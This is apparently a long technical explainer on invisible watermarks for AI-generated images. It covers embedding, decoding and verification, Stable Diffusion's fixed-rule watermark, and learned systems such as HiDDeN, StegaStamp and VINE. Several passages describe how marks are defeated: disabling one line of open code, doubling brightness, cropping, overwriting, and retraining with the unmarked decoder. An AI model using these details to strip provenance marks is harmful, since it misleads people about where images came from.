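# Invisible watermarks added to AI-generated images after generation: how they are embedded, extracted and verified, and what they prove about ownership

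## Invisible watermarks and the three steps of embedding, extracting and verifying

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that is too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a computer program to read. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that marks Google's AI-generated images, traces the first invisible image watermarks to papers from 1994 and 1997. The technique is now also used to mark AI-generated images, which can pass for photographs and may contain nothing else that shows where they came from.

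A picture agency may watermark its stock images to trace copies of them. An AI service may use watermarks to trace an abusive image to the account that requested it, and someone who made a picture may use one to support a claim to the rights in it. A service may also mark everything it produces to disclose that AI made it, which the EU's AI Act now requires providers to do in machine-readable form.

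### One image from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks an online service for a picture of a lighthouse. The service's model generates the image; call it x. Before the customer receives anything, the service passes x to an encoder, E, a program or neural network that takes an image and a message and returns a nearly identical image carrying the message. The message is the payload, m, a string of bits. In the scenario that Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, set out, the payload is an ID that the service has given to one customer and to nobody else. The encoder returns the marked image

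x' = E(x, m)

and the customer only ever gets x'. In many current systems this step is an addition. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, which presents a watermarking model from Meta, compute a faint pattern w from the image and the message, multiply it by a strength α and add it to the picture: x' = x + αw.

The customer posts the lighthouse image on a social network, which shrinks it and compresses it as a JPEG. A stranger saves that copy and reposts it elsewhere. If the service also attached signed metadata, that has probably been lost by now. Signed metadata is information in the image file, such as which tool made the picture, with a cryptographic signature. The main standard is C2PA, whose labels are called Content Credentials. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing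 and screenshots among the things that can strip or break the metadata. The watermark is part of the pixels, so a weakened form of it remains in the copy. OpenAI now adds both signed metadata and a watermark to the images its tools generate.

Somebody then wants to know where the reposted lighthouse came from and gives the copy to a decoder, D, the program or network that reads the payload back:

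m' = D(x')

D receives the compressed copy rather than x' itself, so a few bits of m' may be wrong. The last step has to allow for these errors. A verification function, V, compares m' with the payload m that the verifier expects and returns match or no match; some systems add a third result, undecided. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey by Cao, Li and colleagues, defines V(m', m) as a threshold rule that accepts if the similarity score of the two messages reaches a fixed value. The usual score is bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the decoder read correctly.

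*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) uses a simple verification test. Its experiments use Pixel Seal, which embeds a 256-bit message, and count the watermark as present when at least 192 of the extracted bits (75%) match the expected message. An unmarked image should match about 128 bits by chance, so the threshold is halfway between chance and a perfect match.

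The rule works when the verifier already has a payload to compare. A service that wants to find out which customer ordered the lighthouse image doesn't have one. It has a register, a database that links each payload to a record of who made or owns the image. The service must either read the ID exactly or compare m' with every entry in the register, and comparing with every entry raises the chance of a false match.

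Reading every bit of a watermark correctly is much harder than matching it against a known payload. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured the gap on 85 images. With Pixel Seal at a low strength, and after ordinary JPEG compression (quality 75), the decoder got 98.8% of the bits right, or about three errors in 256. Every image passed a match test against its known payload, but only 27 came back with all 256 bits correct. Designers close that gap with an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits that let a program recover the message when the decoder misreads some of it. The extra bits take up room that the message could have used.

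### False alarms and misses

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that V wrongly declares marked, and the true positive rate is the share of marked images that it correctly declares marked. Both depend on the threshold, which is the share of bits that must match. Raising it from 75% to 90% reduces false positives, but V also misses more marked images that were altered as they were shared online.

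A true positive rate means little alone, since a verifier that accepted every picture would score 100%. Researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate first, then report the share of marked images that the verifier detects. Gowal and colleagues use a false positive rate of 0.1% in their comparisons. They concentrate on rates far below 1% because they expect decoders to run on most of the content that people share online. Even 0.1% is high for some purposes, since a site that checked a million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about a thousand of them.

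Bit accuracy on marked images can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't measure how a system handles unmarked ones. Cao and colleagues point out that a system may read its own marks very well and still raise too many false alarms on images that carry none.

### Checking without the original

The person who checked the lighthouse image had only the reposted copy. Researchers call this blind detection, meaning that the verifier has neither the original image nor, for a generated picture, the prompt that produced it. Gowal and colleagues consider only blind detection, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise for AI images, since the unmarked x never left the service, which may not have kept it.

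Blind decoding is harder because the decoder doesn't have x. With x, a program could align the two pictures, subtract one from the other and examine the difference. Without it, the decoder has to distinguish the watermark from the lighthouse, the sky and the sea, even though the picture's own variation is far larger than the mark. This is possible because the encoder spreads each bit over many pixels, and many tiny shifts in a consistent direction together give evidence of the bit's value.

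The verifier still needs something, though. It needs the decoder, which Cao and colleagues say the provider of the image model typically keeps, so that outsiders depend on whatever checking service the provider opens. It also needs the expected payload, or the register. (Some papers use "blind" for a verifier that lacks even the expected payload; Kazempourradi and colleagues do so, and their figures for "blind" detectors concern that case.)

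A fingerprint solves a related problem without changing the image. A service computes this short numerical summary from an image and stores it, so that it can later find copies by similarity. Unlike watermarks, fingerprints work on archives that nobody ever marked. However, the service has to store a summary of every image, and Gowal and colleagues found that false matches increase as the database grows.

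### Marks added afterwards and marks made during generation

The encoder in the lighthouse example ran after the image model had finished, so its mark is a post-processing watermark, which most papers call post-hoc. A separate program adds this kind of watermark to a finished image, which can come from any model or be a photograph. An in-generation watermark is created as the image is generated, so it is tied to the model that makes the image. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the final stage of a diffusion model (the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion) so that every picture the model produces carries a given signature. Other schemes write a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Papers sometimes classify the same system differently. Cao and colleagues class Google's SynthID as in-generation, but Gowal and colleagues describe an encoder that works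 on finished pictures, and their account is more authoritative because they built the image version.

### What a match establishes

A match means only that the decoder's bits agree with some payload. The conclusions it supports depend on what the payload stands for.

Some marks support only one conclusion, that an AI service made the image. A mark used for this need not carry a message. Cao and colleagues call such marks zero-bit because they are either present or absent. Gowal and colleagues distinguish looking for a mark from judging, by eye or by software, whether an unmarked picture seems artificial. They say that detectors for unmarked pictures are generally less reliable, and that even a good one would not identify a picture's exact origin.

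A payload can narrow the origin to one service or one model. OpenAI runs a public page where anyone can upload a file to check it for C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark. A positive result ties the image to OpenAI's tools, but according to OpenAI, an image with no detected signal may still be its own if someone stripped the metadata, if edits degraded the watermark, or if the image dates from before the company added these signals.

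If a service gives each account its own payload, a match can identify a customer. This requires that the service's register of payloads is accurate, that the service is willing to share what it records, and that the account holder was the person using the account. A match points to the account that ordered the original picture, even if someone else has since cropped it, added a caption and posted it as their own.

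A watermark is evidence about which service made an image and which account ordered it, but ownership is a legal question that depends on copyright law, the service's terms and what each person contributed. OpenAI says a positive result from its own checker shows that the company's tools generated the image, but not whether the image is true, whether anyone has altered it since or whether the person using it has legal title to it. A payload that names a person can still help that person's case. Cao and colleagues describe users who mark their own output to assert authorship, but such a mark records an assertion, which a court or an opponent may dispute.

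### Invisibility, robustness and payload length

Designers want a watermark that is invisible, survives ordinary edits such as compression, resizing and cropping, and carries a long payload. Improving any one of these properties weakens the other two.

The common measure of invisibility is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels how little the marked image differs from the original. For pictures with 256 brightness levels per colour channel,

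PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of x and x'. Higher means closer. At 48 dB a typical pixel value has moved by about one level out of 255, and at 40 dB by about two and a half. As an average, PSNR can hide a small ugly patch. Souček and colleagues note that squared error treats smooth and textured areas alike, whereas people spot flaws much more easily in a clear sky than in foliage. In the human trials that Gowal and colleagues ran, one version of TrustMark, Adobe's watermark, did well on the automatic measures and poorly with the raters.

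The conflict between invisibility and robustness is easiest to see at the extremes. As Souček and colleagues put it, the ideal mark for invisibility is no mark at all, which nobody can read, and the ideal mark for robustness is plainly visible. Between the two, a designer turns the strength α up or down. Kazempourradi and colleagues did this with Pixel Seal and then compressed the images as JPEGs:

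| Strength α | PSNR | Bit accuracy after JPEG | Images with all 256 bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.6 dB | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.15 | 48.3 dB | 98.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 45.9 dB | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.1 dB | 99.9% | 87.1% |

Most of the gain in bit accuracy comes at low watermark strengths. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers image quality by almost six decibels and raises bit accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so it makes sense only for a verifier who needs every bit to be correct.

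Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, explain why compression damages watermarks so much. JPEG saves space by discarding faint, fine detail that people hardly notice, which is also where a watermark is least noticeable. The designer can make the mark more robust to compression only by using a stronger signal.

Cropping and rotation leave the pattern at much the same strength but move it, so the decoder looks for each bit in the wrong place. Embedding the pattern more strongly does not fix this. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped images to the middle half of each side, Video Seal, an earlier Meta model with a 256-bit payload, fell to 50.3% bit accuracy, which is about chance. Pixel Seal at strength 0.15 kept 82.6%. Meta's Watermark Anything, which estimates pixel by pixel where a mark is present and carries only 32 bits, kept 96.4%. Its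 lead may come partly from its short payload and partly from its design, but the test does not separate the two effects.

A longer payload leaves less of the image for each bit. Bistroń and Piotrowski treat the signal behind each bit as its amplitude multiplied by the area it occupies. Their test system divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into square blocks, one per bit, so each block is 32 pixels wide for a 64-bit payload but only 2 pixels wide for 16,384 bits. To keep the same signal per bit in the smaller blocks, the designer would have to make the pattern far stronger, and therefore easier to see.

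A fair test of this trade-off changes the payload while holding image quality steady. Comparing Video Seal, which embeds 256 bits, with ChunkySeal, a scaled-up version that embeds 1,024, comes close to this. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the two had nearly the same PSNR (44.8 dB for Video Seal and 44.4 dB for ChunkySeal), but after JPEG compression Video Seal kept 99.7% of its bits and ChunkySeal kept 93.4%. On a set of small photographs, ChunkySeal dropped to 78.9%. Its developers had reported robustness much like that of the 256-bit model, and Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that achieving this took an encoder about ninety times larger. A larger network can evidently reduce the trade-off, but it did not eliminate it in the independent test.

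The payload's length also determines how much the watermark depends on outside records. A payload of a few dozen bits is in practice an identifier that points to a database, and Bistroń and Piotrowski note that it becomes useless once access to the database ends. A payload of many thousands of bits could hold the author's name, the licence, the editing history and a cryptographic signature inside the picture. The systems that companies have widely deployed so far carry far fewer bits.

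## A watermark computed by fixed rules: the one shipped with Stable Diffusion

In August 2022 the CompVis research group in Munich and the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and run at home. It came with a reference script, a short program that ran the model on a prompt, added an invisible watermark to the picture and saved it. The watermark was meant to help viewers identify the images as machine-generated. *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy* (Xing, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the script used invisible-watermark, an open-source Python package.

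The package's default method applies the same few calculations to every image instead of using a trained network, so a reader can work through embedding and extracting a bit by hand.

### Writing one bit into one block

Wang (2023), in *invisible-watermark*, the package's documentation, calls the default method dwtDct, after the two transforms it combines.

The encoder first converts the image from red, green and blue values to YUV, where the Y channel holds brightness and U and V hold colour. It changes only U, which measures roughly how blue a pixel is for its brightness. Wang gives image quality as the reason for using only this channel. People notice small errors in colour less than in brightness.

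The encoder next applies the discrete wavelet transform, or DWT, which splits a picture into a half-size coarse version and three sets of fine detail. The package uses the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet. For each square of four pixels, the coarse value is their sum divided by two, and three other numbers record how the pixels differ from side to side, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. These four numbers are enough to rebuild the four pixels exactly. The encoder writes the watermark only in the coarse version, because compression and noise damage fine detail first.

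The encoder then cuts the coarse version into blocks of 4 by 4 values, so that each block covers 8 by 8 pixels of the original channel. In Wang's description, it applies the discrete cosine transform, or DCT, to each block. This converts the block's 16 values into 16 coefficients, each giving the amount of one wave pattern in the block. The first pattern is flat, so its coefficient reflects the block's average colour. The other 15 patterns vary across the block, some slowly and some quickly. The encoder leaves the first coefficient unchanged and hides the bit in the largest of the other 15.

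The rule for hiding it uses a fixed step of 36. If c is the chosen coefficient and ⌊c / 36⌋ is the number of whole 36s in it, the new value is

c' = 36 · (⌊c / 36⌋ + 0.25) for bit 0

c' = 36 · (⌊c / 36⌋ + 0.75) for bit 1

A coefficient of 100, for example, contains two whole 36s, which make 72. The encoder replaces 100 with 81 (72 + 9) to write a 0, or with 99 (72 + 27) to write a 1. For a negative coefficient, it applies the rule to the absolute value and then restores the sign. Finally, it reverses both transforms and the colour conversion to produce the watermarked image.

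The decoder repeats the transforms, divides the largest ripple coefficient in the block by 36 and keeps only the remainder, which is 9 for 81 and 27 for 99. A remainder above 18 means 1, and anything else means 0. The method works without the original image because this calculation doesn't use the coefficient's original value of 100.

Both targets are 9 away from the nearest point at which the decoded bit changes, so any disturbance smaller than 9 leaves the bit intact. If compression pushes 81 up to 89, the remainder is 17 and the decoder still reads 0. At 91 the remainder is 19 and it reads 1. If 81 falls below 72, the remainder jumps from 0 to nearly 36 and the decoder also reads 1.

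A larger step would let the watermark survive more distortion, but it would also change the picture more. With a step of 36, the coefficient typically moves by about 14 and never by more than 27. A shift of 14, spread over the 64 pixels of a block, changes U by less than two levels out of 255.

### Thirty blocks for every bit

The first Stable Diffusion models made images of 512 by 512 pixels, which gives 4,096 blocks. The reference script's message was 136 bits long. The encoder assigns the bits to blocks in reading order and starts again from the first bit when it runs out, so each bit is stored in about 30 blocks spread across the image. The decoder averages the readings for each bit and takes the majority.

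If compression flips the reading in one block out of five at random, a payload bit comes out wrong only when about half or more of its 30 blocks fail, which happens fewer than three times in 10,000. Averaging helps less as the damage gets heavier. If two blocks in five fail, about one payload bit in seven comes out wrong, and if an edit makes every reading random, averaging cannot recover the payload.

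### The same text in every image

The 136 bits encode the 17-character text "StableDiffusionV1" at eight bits per character. The script wrote this text into every image, whoever ran it and whatever the prompt. Stability AI's later code for SDXL, a larger model from 2023, instead wrote a 48-bit number that was also the same in every image.

The release included a small test program that reads the mark. According to Qodo's *Testing Image Watermark Detection Implementation in Stable Diffusion*, it extracts the bytes and tries to decode them as text. This check is demanding because the script adds no error-correcting code, so a single wrong bit can turn "V1" into "V3".

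A verifier who knows the text can count matching bits instead. If unmarked images gave random bits, fewer than one in a million would match 97 or more of the 136. But real unmarked images don't give random bits. In a smooth picture, the largest ripple coefficient in most blocks is below 18, so its remainder is too, and the decoder reads 0 almost everywhere. Half of the text's bits are zeros, so an all-zero reading matches 68 of them, the same as the average for random bits.

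A match suggests that somebody ran the picture through Stable Diffusion's script, but it doesn't prove it, because the package and the text are both public and anyone can write "StableDiffusionV1" into a photograph. The script also embeds the same 17 characters for every user, so the mark can't settle a dispute between two people who both claim to have made the same picture.

The package accepts other messages, so a user could replace the model's name with their own. That would record a claim to the picture, but the next person to handle the file could write in another name. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods that includes DWT-DCT, tested overwriting one watermark with another and found that some methods are highly vulnerable to it even though they withstand ordinary edits.

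### How often the decoder fails

Wang warns that the package may decode its own mark incorrectly even when nobody has edited the image. The embedding rule is one cause. Suppose the largest coefficient in a block is 100 and the next largest is 95. Writing a 0 lowers the 100 to 81, so the decoder, which uses the largest coefficient, uses the 95 instead. That leaves a remainder of 23, which decodes as a 1. Wang also lists screenshots of web pages and posters with a uniform background as known problem cases. Pure white may be part of the problem, since its pixel values are already at their maximum and can only be lowered.

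Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, measured the effect. They ran the package with a 48-bit payload on 5,000 generated images of 512 by 512 pixels and compared it with Stable Signature, their own in-generation method. The last four columns give bit accuracy:

| Method | PSNR | Unedited | Cropped to 10% | Brightness doubled | Crop, brightness and JPEG together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
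| DWT-DCT (Stable Diffusion's package) | 39.5 dB | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Stable Signature | 30.0 dB | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The package changes the image much less, but its watermark is less reliable. To keep false positives to one in a million with 48 bits, Fernandez and colleagues require 41 matching bits, or 85%. At 86% accuracy, the average image marked by the package barely passes even before any editing. After any of the three edits, the decoder does no better than chance.

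The watermark survived a change in brightness in Wang's own test, but doubling the brightness destroys it. Doubling the brightness also doubles the coefficients, except where pixels reach the maximum, so 81 becomes 162 and 99 becomes 198. Both leave a remainder of exactly 18 when divided by 36, the point at which the decoder cannot tell 0 from 1. The same happens to every coefficient the encoder has set, so averaging across blocks cannot recover the bits. A milder change moves the small coefficients by less than 9, so the decoder still reads them correctly.

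Wang also reports that the mark survives JPEG compression, based on one test picture of about 1920 by 1080 pixels with a 64-bit message. That picture has roughly 500 blocks for each bit, compared with about 30 in Stable Diffusion's images. The documentation does not give the compression level. The combined test by Fernandez and colleagues includes JPEG, but its crop and brightness change alone could explain the failure.

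How much of the mark survives depends heavily on JPEG's quality setting. JPEG also applies a cosine transform to each colour channel, and it rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. In the table that most software uses for the colour channels, the steps for ripples at quality 50 run from 18 to 99. Rounding can move a coefficient by up to half a step, so the largest possible shift is between 9 and about 50, depending on the ripple. The watermark's tolerance is 9. At quality 80 the steps are 40% as large, and the slower ripples move by 4 or less.

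The decoder finds each block by counting from the top left corner of the image, so a crop usually shifts the grid and the decoder mixes parts of neighbouring blocks. Even when the grid lines up, a narrower image has fewer blocks in each row, so the decoder assigns them to the wrong bits. Halving the image's width and height puts four old blocks into each new one. In Wang's test the mark failed after a crop, a 50% resize and a 30-degree rotation. Social networks routinely resize pictures, so resizing may matter more than compression for an image that has circulated online.

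### An optional step in open code

Stable Diffusion's users have the script that generates the images, and adding the watermark is a separate step at the end of it. Fernandez and colleagues observe that disabling a single line of the source code skips this step. Users therefore don't need to attack the watermark in the finished image, and the image loses no quality. Many users load the model into other software and never run the script. One common implementation of SDXL applies the watermark only if the user has installed the watermarking package separately.

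The same separation between watermark and image model is an advantage for a company that runs its model on its own servers. Gowal and colleagues chose a post-processing design for SynthID partly because engineers can update it, or turn it on and off, without changing the image model. Google's customers receive only the finished picture, so they cannot turn the watermarking off.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked how often images from widely used services carry the mark. They generated images with 50 services and ran the package's decoder on all of them. At the time, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX models, used the package in some of their open models. The researchers found invisible watermarks in eight of the 50 services. Google and Stability AI disclose the marks in two of these,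 Gemini and DreamStudio. The other six services had not mentioned any watermark, and five of them marked only some of their images.

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the researchers tried the built-in generation tools for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. The decoder found the mark in none of the images, although the models' developers had supplied code for adding it. The decoder fails often and may have missed some marks, but their absence across so many services suggests that operators do not run the watermarking code.

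The package is still widely downloaded. PyPI Stats lists about 135,000 downloads of *invisible-watermark* over thirty days in the summer of 2026, though that figure may include automated tests and mirror sites. The latest version is still 0.2.0, from July 2023.

### Putting the mark inside the model

Stable Signature was a response to this weakness. Stable Diffusion first produces a compressed representation of the picture, which its last component, the latent decoder, turns into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues retrain only the latent decoder, using a watermark reader that they trained beforehand and keep fixed. One term of the training objective penalises the decoder when the reader fails to find a chosen 48-bit signature in the picture, and another penalises visible differences from the original decoder's output. Retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer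 than 500 images. The retrained decoder marks every picture as it produces it, so the script has no separate watermarking line to disable.

A developer can also give each customer a copy of the model with its own signature, whereas a fixed text would be the same in every copy. In a simulation with 100,000 such copies, Fernandez and colleagues traced 98% of unedited images to the right one. After the combined crop, brightness change and JPEG compression, they traced 40%. They saw no false accusations, because the matching threshold was strict enough to leave doubtful images unattributed. The signature identifies only the copy of the model that generated the image, and the customer may have shared that copy with others.

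Rijsbosch and colleagues favour marks of this kind for open models because those who deploy a model would have to remove the mark deliberately, whereas now they have to add it. Fernandez and colleagues found that further training aimed at erasing the signature tended to spoil the images before it erased the signature, but that erasing it was much easier for someone who had the original, unmarked component. A developer can guard against this by never publishing the unmarked component, but it is too late for the first Stable Diffusion models, whose unmarked latent decoder has been public since 2022.

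## Training an encoder and a decoder together: HiDDeN, StegaStamp and Pixel Seal

Stable Signature needs a working watermark decoder before the image model is retrained. Fernandez and colleagues trained theirs together with a temporary encoder. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018), from Stanford University, introduced this method.

The package shipped with Stable Diffusion hides a bit with a hand-written rule that moves the largest coefficient in a block to one of two positions. HiDDeN instead trains two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the decoder can read what the encoder writes. A designer who wants the mark to survive a new kind of edit adds that edit to the training and retrains the networks.

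### One training step

Training a HiDDeN model takes roughly 170,000 steps. Each step uses twelve photographs from a set of 10,000, which Zhu and colleagues shrank to 128 by 128 pixels for their watermarking tests, and pairs each one with a random 30-bit payload. If the payload never changed, the encoder would learn to write only that one.

The encoder passes a photograph x through several layers of small filters. It then attaches a full copy of the payload at every pixel position, so that later layers can write any bit anywhere in the picture, and returns the marked image x'. The noise layer, a set of simulated distortions with no weights, then damages x', for example by blurring it or cutting out a small square. The decoder averages its readings over the whole damaged picture, so it can handle a crop of any size, and returns 30 numbers, one for each bit.

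A third network, the adversary, receives an original or a marked image and estimates the probability that it carries a message. The program then calculates the loss, a single number that measures how badly the step went:

L = L_M + λ_I · L_I + λ_G · L_G

- L_M is the message error, the average squared difference between the payload bits and the decoder's output.
- L_I is the image difference, the average squared difference between the pixel values of x and x'. This is the MSE used to calculate PSNR.
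- L_G is the adversarial term, which rises with the adversary's confidence that x' carries a mark.

The two λ values set the weight of the image terms relative to the message error. In the watermarking tests, λ_I was 0.7 and λ_G was 0.001.

Finally, the program calculates the gradient for each weight in the encoder and decoder, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the same step, it trains the adversary to recognise marked images better, so the encoder's task becomes harder over time. After training, a user needs only the encoder and the decoder.

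The image terms stop the encoder from covering the photograph with an obvious pattern, which the message error alone would allow. The adversary detects flaws that squared error misses. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model without the adversary, the pictures had visible artefacts that the full model's pictures did not.

### A stand-in for JPEG

Training improves the encoder by tracing the decoder's errors back through the noise layer to the pixels the encoder produced. This requires the gradient at each stage, which measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. Blurring and cropping have useful gradients, but JPEG compression does not, because it rounds. Coefficients of 7.2 and 7.3 both become 7, so a small change in the input usually leaves the output the same and the gradient is zero. Training then can't adjust the encoder to survive compression.

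*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper about protecting people's photographs from misuse in image generators, measured the gradient through JPEG compression. The gradient was zero at every pixel with standard JPEG, but non-zero at every pixel when a substitute replaced the rounding step.

Zhu and colleagues tried two substitutes for JPEG that have usable gradients and discard roughly the same kind of detail. JPEG rounds high-frequency coefficients most coarsely. Of the 64 coefficients in each block, the first substitute keeps only the 25 lowest-frequency ones in the brightness channel and the 9 lowest in each colour channel, and sets the rest to zero. The second deletes coefficients at random, and is more likely to delete those that JPEG rounds coarsely.

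Later systems stay closer to real compression. StegaStamp replaces rounding with a curve that shrinks values below 0.5 towards zero and leaves larger ones alone. Souček and colleagues use a straight-through estimator in Pixel Seal, which runs real JPEG on the image but calculates the gradient as if JPEG had left the image unchanged:

x̃ = x' + nograd(T(x') − x')

Here T is the real compression, and nograd marks the part that the gradient calculation ignores. MBRS, a system from 2021, mixes real JPEG, simulated JPEG and undistorted images during training, according to *ReliaGuard* (2026).

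### HiDDeN's tests

Zhu and colleagues trained eight watermarking models: one without distortion, six with a single kind of distortion each, and a "combined" model with a different distortion in each batch. They measured bit accuracy on 1,000 photographs not used in training.

The model trained without distortion did no better than chance after cropping or after real JPEG compression at quality 50. A model trained on simulated JPEG read 85% of the bits correctly after real JPEG, so the substitute worked, but the model still got four or five of the 30 bits wrong. The combined model usually came close to the models trained on a single distortion. In a test that kept one square of the marked image and filled the rest with the unmarked original, it read 94% of the bits correctly, compared with 97% for the model trained only on that distortion.

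Training for robustness reduced image quality. The model trained without distortion reached a PSNR of 44.6 dB in the brightness channel, compared with 33.6 dB for the combined model and 30.1 dB for one of the JPEG models. At 33.6 dB, a typical brightness value differs from the original by more than five levels out of 255.

Zhu and colleagues also compared HiDDeN with Digimarc, a commercial watermark whose workings are secret. Digimarc's software reports only success or failure, so they counted a bit accuracy of at least 95% for HiDDeN as a successful read, reasoning that an error-correcting code could repair the remaining errors. When they kept only a tenth of each image's area, HiDDeN passed and Digimarc failed on all ten images. Digimarc did better against blur and JPEG. The comparison is rough because it used only ten images, marked by hand, and an estimated payload length, but it suggests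 that HiDDeN's advantage in 2018 was limited to edits such as cropping, which older frequency-based methods handled badly.

Another experiment tested whether an outsider could tell which images carried a message, using separate HiDDeN models that embedded far more data than a watermark would. Detection software was right 98% of the time when it had access to the trained model, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, when it had just the design and training data and had to train its own copies. Each training run starts from different random weights and produces its own pattern, so hiding that pattern requires keeping the trained weights secret.

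### StegaStamp: marks that survive printing

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, set out to hide a web link in a printed photograph so that people could open it by pointing a phone at the picture. The mark therefore had to survive the printer, the lighting, the camera and the angle of the phone. HiDDeN's noise layer did not tilt or stretch the picture.

StegaStamp's noise layer simulates the effects of printing and photographing an image. It moves each corner by up to 10% of the image's width, as if the camera were at an angle. It then adds motion blur and poor focus, shifts the colours, brightness and contrast, adds camera noise, and applies simulated JPEG compression at a quality between 50 and 100. The encoder writes 100 bits into an image of 400 by 400 pixels. The loss resembles HiDDeN's but adds a term called LPIPS, which uses a separate network to estimate how different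 two images look to people.

Tancik and colleagues found that they had to introduce these demands gradually. The weights on the image terms stay at zero until the decoder reads accurately, then rise. The distortions also start at zero strength, and the tilt grows most slowly because it disrupts training most.

The StegaStamp researchers tested their system on three printers and three screens, using a webcam, a phone and a professional camera. They photographed 105 marked images in all 18 combinations, and the decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly over the 1,890 photographs. Average accuracy for each combination ranged from 95.9%, for an office printer and the webcam, to 99.8%, for the professional camera and any of the screens. The conditions were favourable, with fixed lighting, a tripod and pictures cropped by hand. The researchers also recovered messages from handheld video indoors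 and outdoors, where the weakest part was the separate network that finds the picture in the frame.

Even when bit accuracy was high, the link could not always be recovered. The StegaStamp prototype uses 40 of its bits for an error-correcting code that protects a 56-bit message, and it recovers the message only if fewer than five bits are wrong. With the office printer and the webcam, about a quarter of the photographs had six or more wrong bits. The 56 bits only identify the link, so StegaStamp also depends on a register.

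The mark was also fairly visible. In tests on 500 images, PSNR was 29.9 dB for a 50-bit payload, 28.5 dB for 100 bits and 21.8 dB for 200 bits. At 28.5 dB, the mark changes a typical pixel value by nearly ten levels out of 255. Tancik and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern sometimes shows in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky.

### The simulated distortions decide what survives

Tancik and colleagues trained the same networks four times with different noise layers, then printed marked pictures on a consumer printer and photographed them with a phone. The decoder read 49% of the bits correctly when trained with no distortions and 51% when trained with only colour changes, noise and JPEG, and neither result is better than chance. Trained with only tilt and blur, it read 89%, and with all of these distortions it read 99%. HiDDeN, which they ran with its original 30-bit payload, read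 65%.

Such training can generalize poorly. Light Field Messaging, an earlier system, was trained on more than a million photographs of screens, taken with 25 combinations of display and camera. In the StegaStamp tests, it read 93% of the bits correctly from a screen but only 61% from paper.

Some robustness carries over to edits not used in training. The model trained only on tilt and blur also handled JPEG compression better, probably because blur and JPEG both remove fine detail. StegaStamp's decoder still worked when an object covered part of the picture, although its noise layer never simulated that.

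Bistroń and Piotrowski describe training with a noise layer as the most widely used way to make learned watermarks robust. They also note a basic limitation of the method. The gradient has to pass through the noise layer, so training can include an edit only if the edit, or a substitute for it, is differentiable.

Wu, Zeng and Lu (2026) argue in *ARIW-Framework* that the common practice of chaining many distortions together fits no single distortion well. Their encoder simulates the distortions side by side and gives each its own weight. With a 100-bit payload and a PSNR of about 42 dB, more than 99.5% of the bits survived JPEG compression at quality 50. There was still a trade-off between invisibility and robustness, as that figure fell to roughly 76% when they reduced the watermark's strength to raise PSNR to about 50 dB.

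Ordinary noise layers also don't simulate deliberate attacks on a mark. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares recent neural watermarks with a classic hand-designed method. Under the paper's realistic conditions, the classic method was more secure against sophisticated attacks and about as robust to ordinary edits. Neural networks have replaced fixed rules in most new systems, but this result suggests that they did so because they are easier to adapt, and that they are not better in every respect.

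### VINE: surviving edits by generative models

Edits made from written instructions are newer and especially hard to simulate. An editing model such as Instruct-Pix2Pix takes a picture and an instruction, for example to turn summer into winter, and generates a new version. It often changes parts of the picture that the instruction doesn't mention, and it can remove the watermark.

In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a watermark to withstand such edits. Putting an editing model in the noise layer was impractical because the model works in many steps, and computing gradients through all of them needs too much memory. A straight-through estimator also failed when they used it from the start of training.

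Researchers looked for a substitute for generative editing that would take less computation during training. They added artificial patterns to 1,000 images, some varying slowly across the picture and some quickly, and compared the images before and after editing. Most editing models erased the fine and medium patterns and left the slowly varying ones almost intact. Several kinds of blur did the same, but JPEG compression did not. The researchers therefore added blur to the noise layer, which pushed the encoder to write its message in slowly varying patterns.

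A simple encoder trained on common distortions kept a detectable mark in 33% of images after editing by a model called UltraEdit. Adding blur to the training raised this to 62% but lowered image quality, measured by PSNR, from 38.2 to 35.9 dB. Lu and colleagues recovered the lost quality by replacing the encoder with SDXL-Turbo, a pretrained model that generates an image in one step, and adapting it to take a picture and a 100-bit payload. The resulting watermark, VINE-B, had a PSNR of 40.5 dB and was detected in 81% of edited images. When they trained a later version of the same network from random weights, detection hardly changed but quality fell, so the pretrained weights mainly helped to hide the mark.

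VINE-R is VINE-B trained further on images that Instruct-Pix2Pix had edited. By this stage, the networks and the straight-through estimator already worked.

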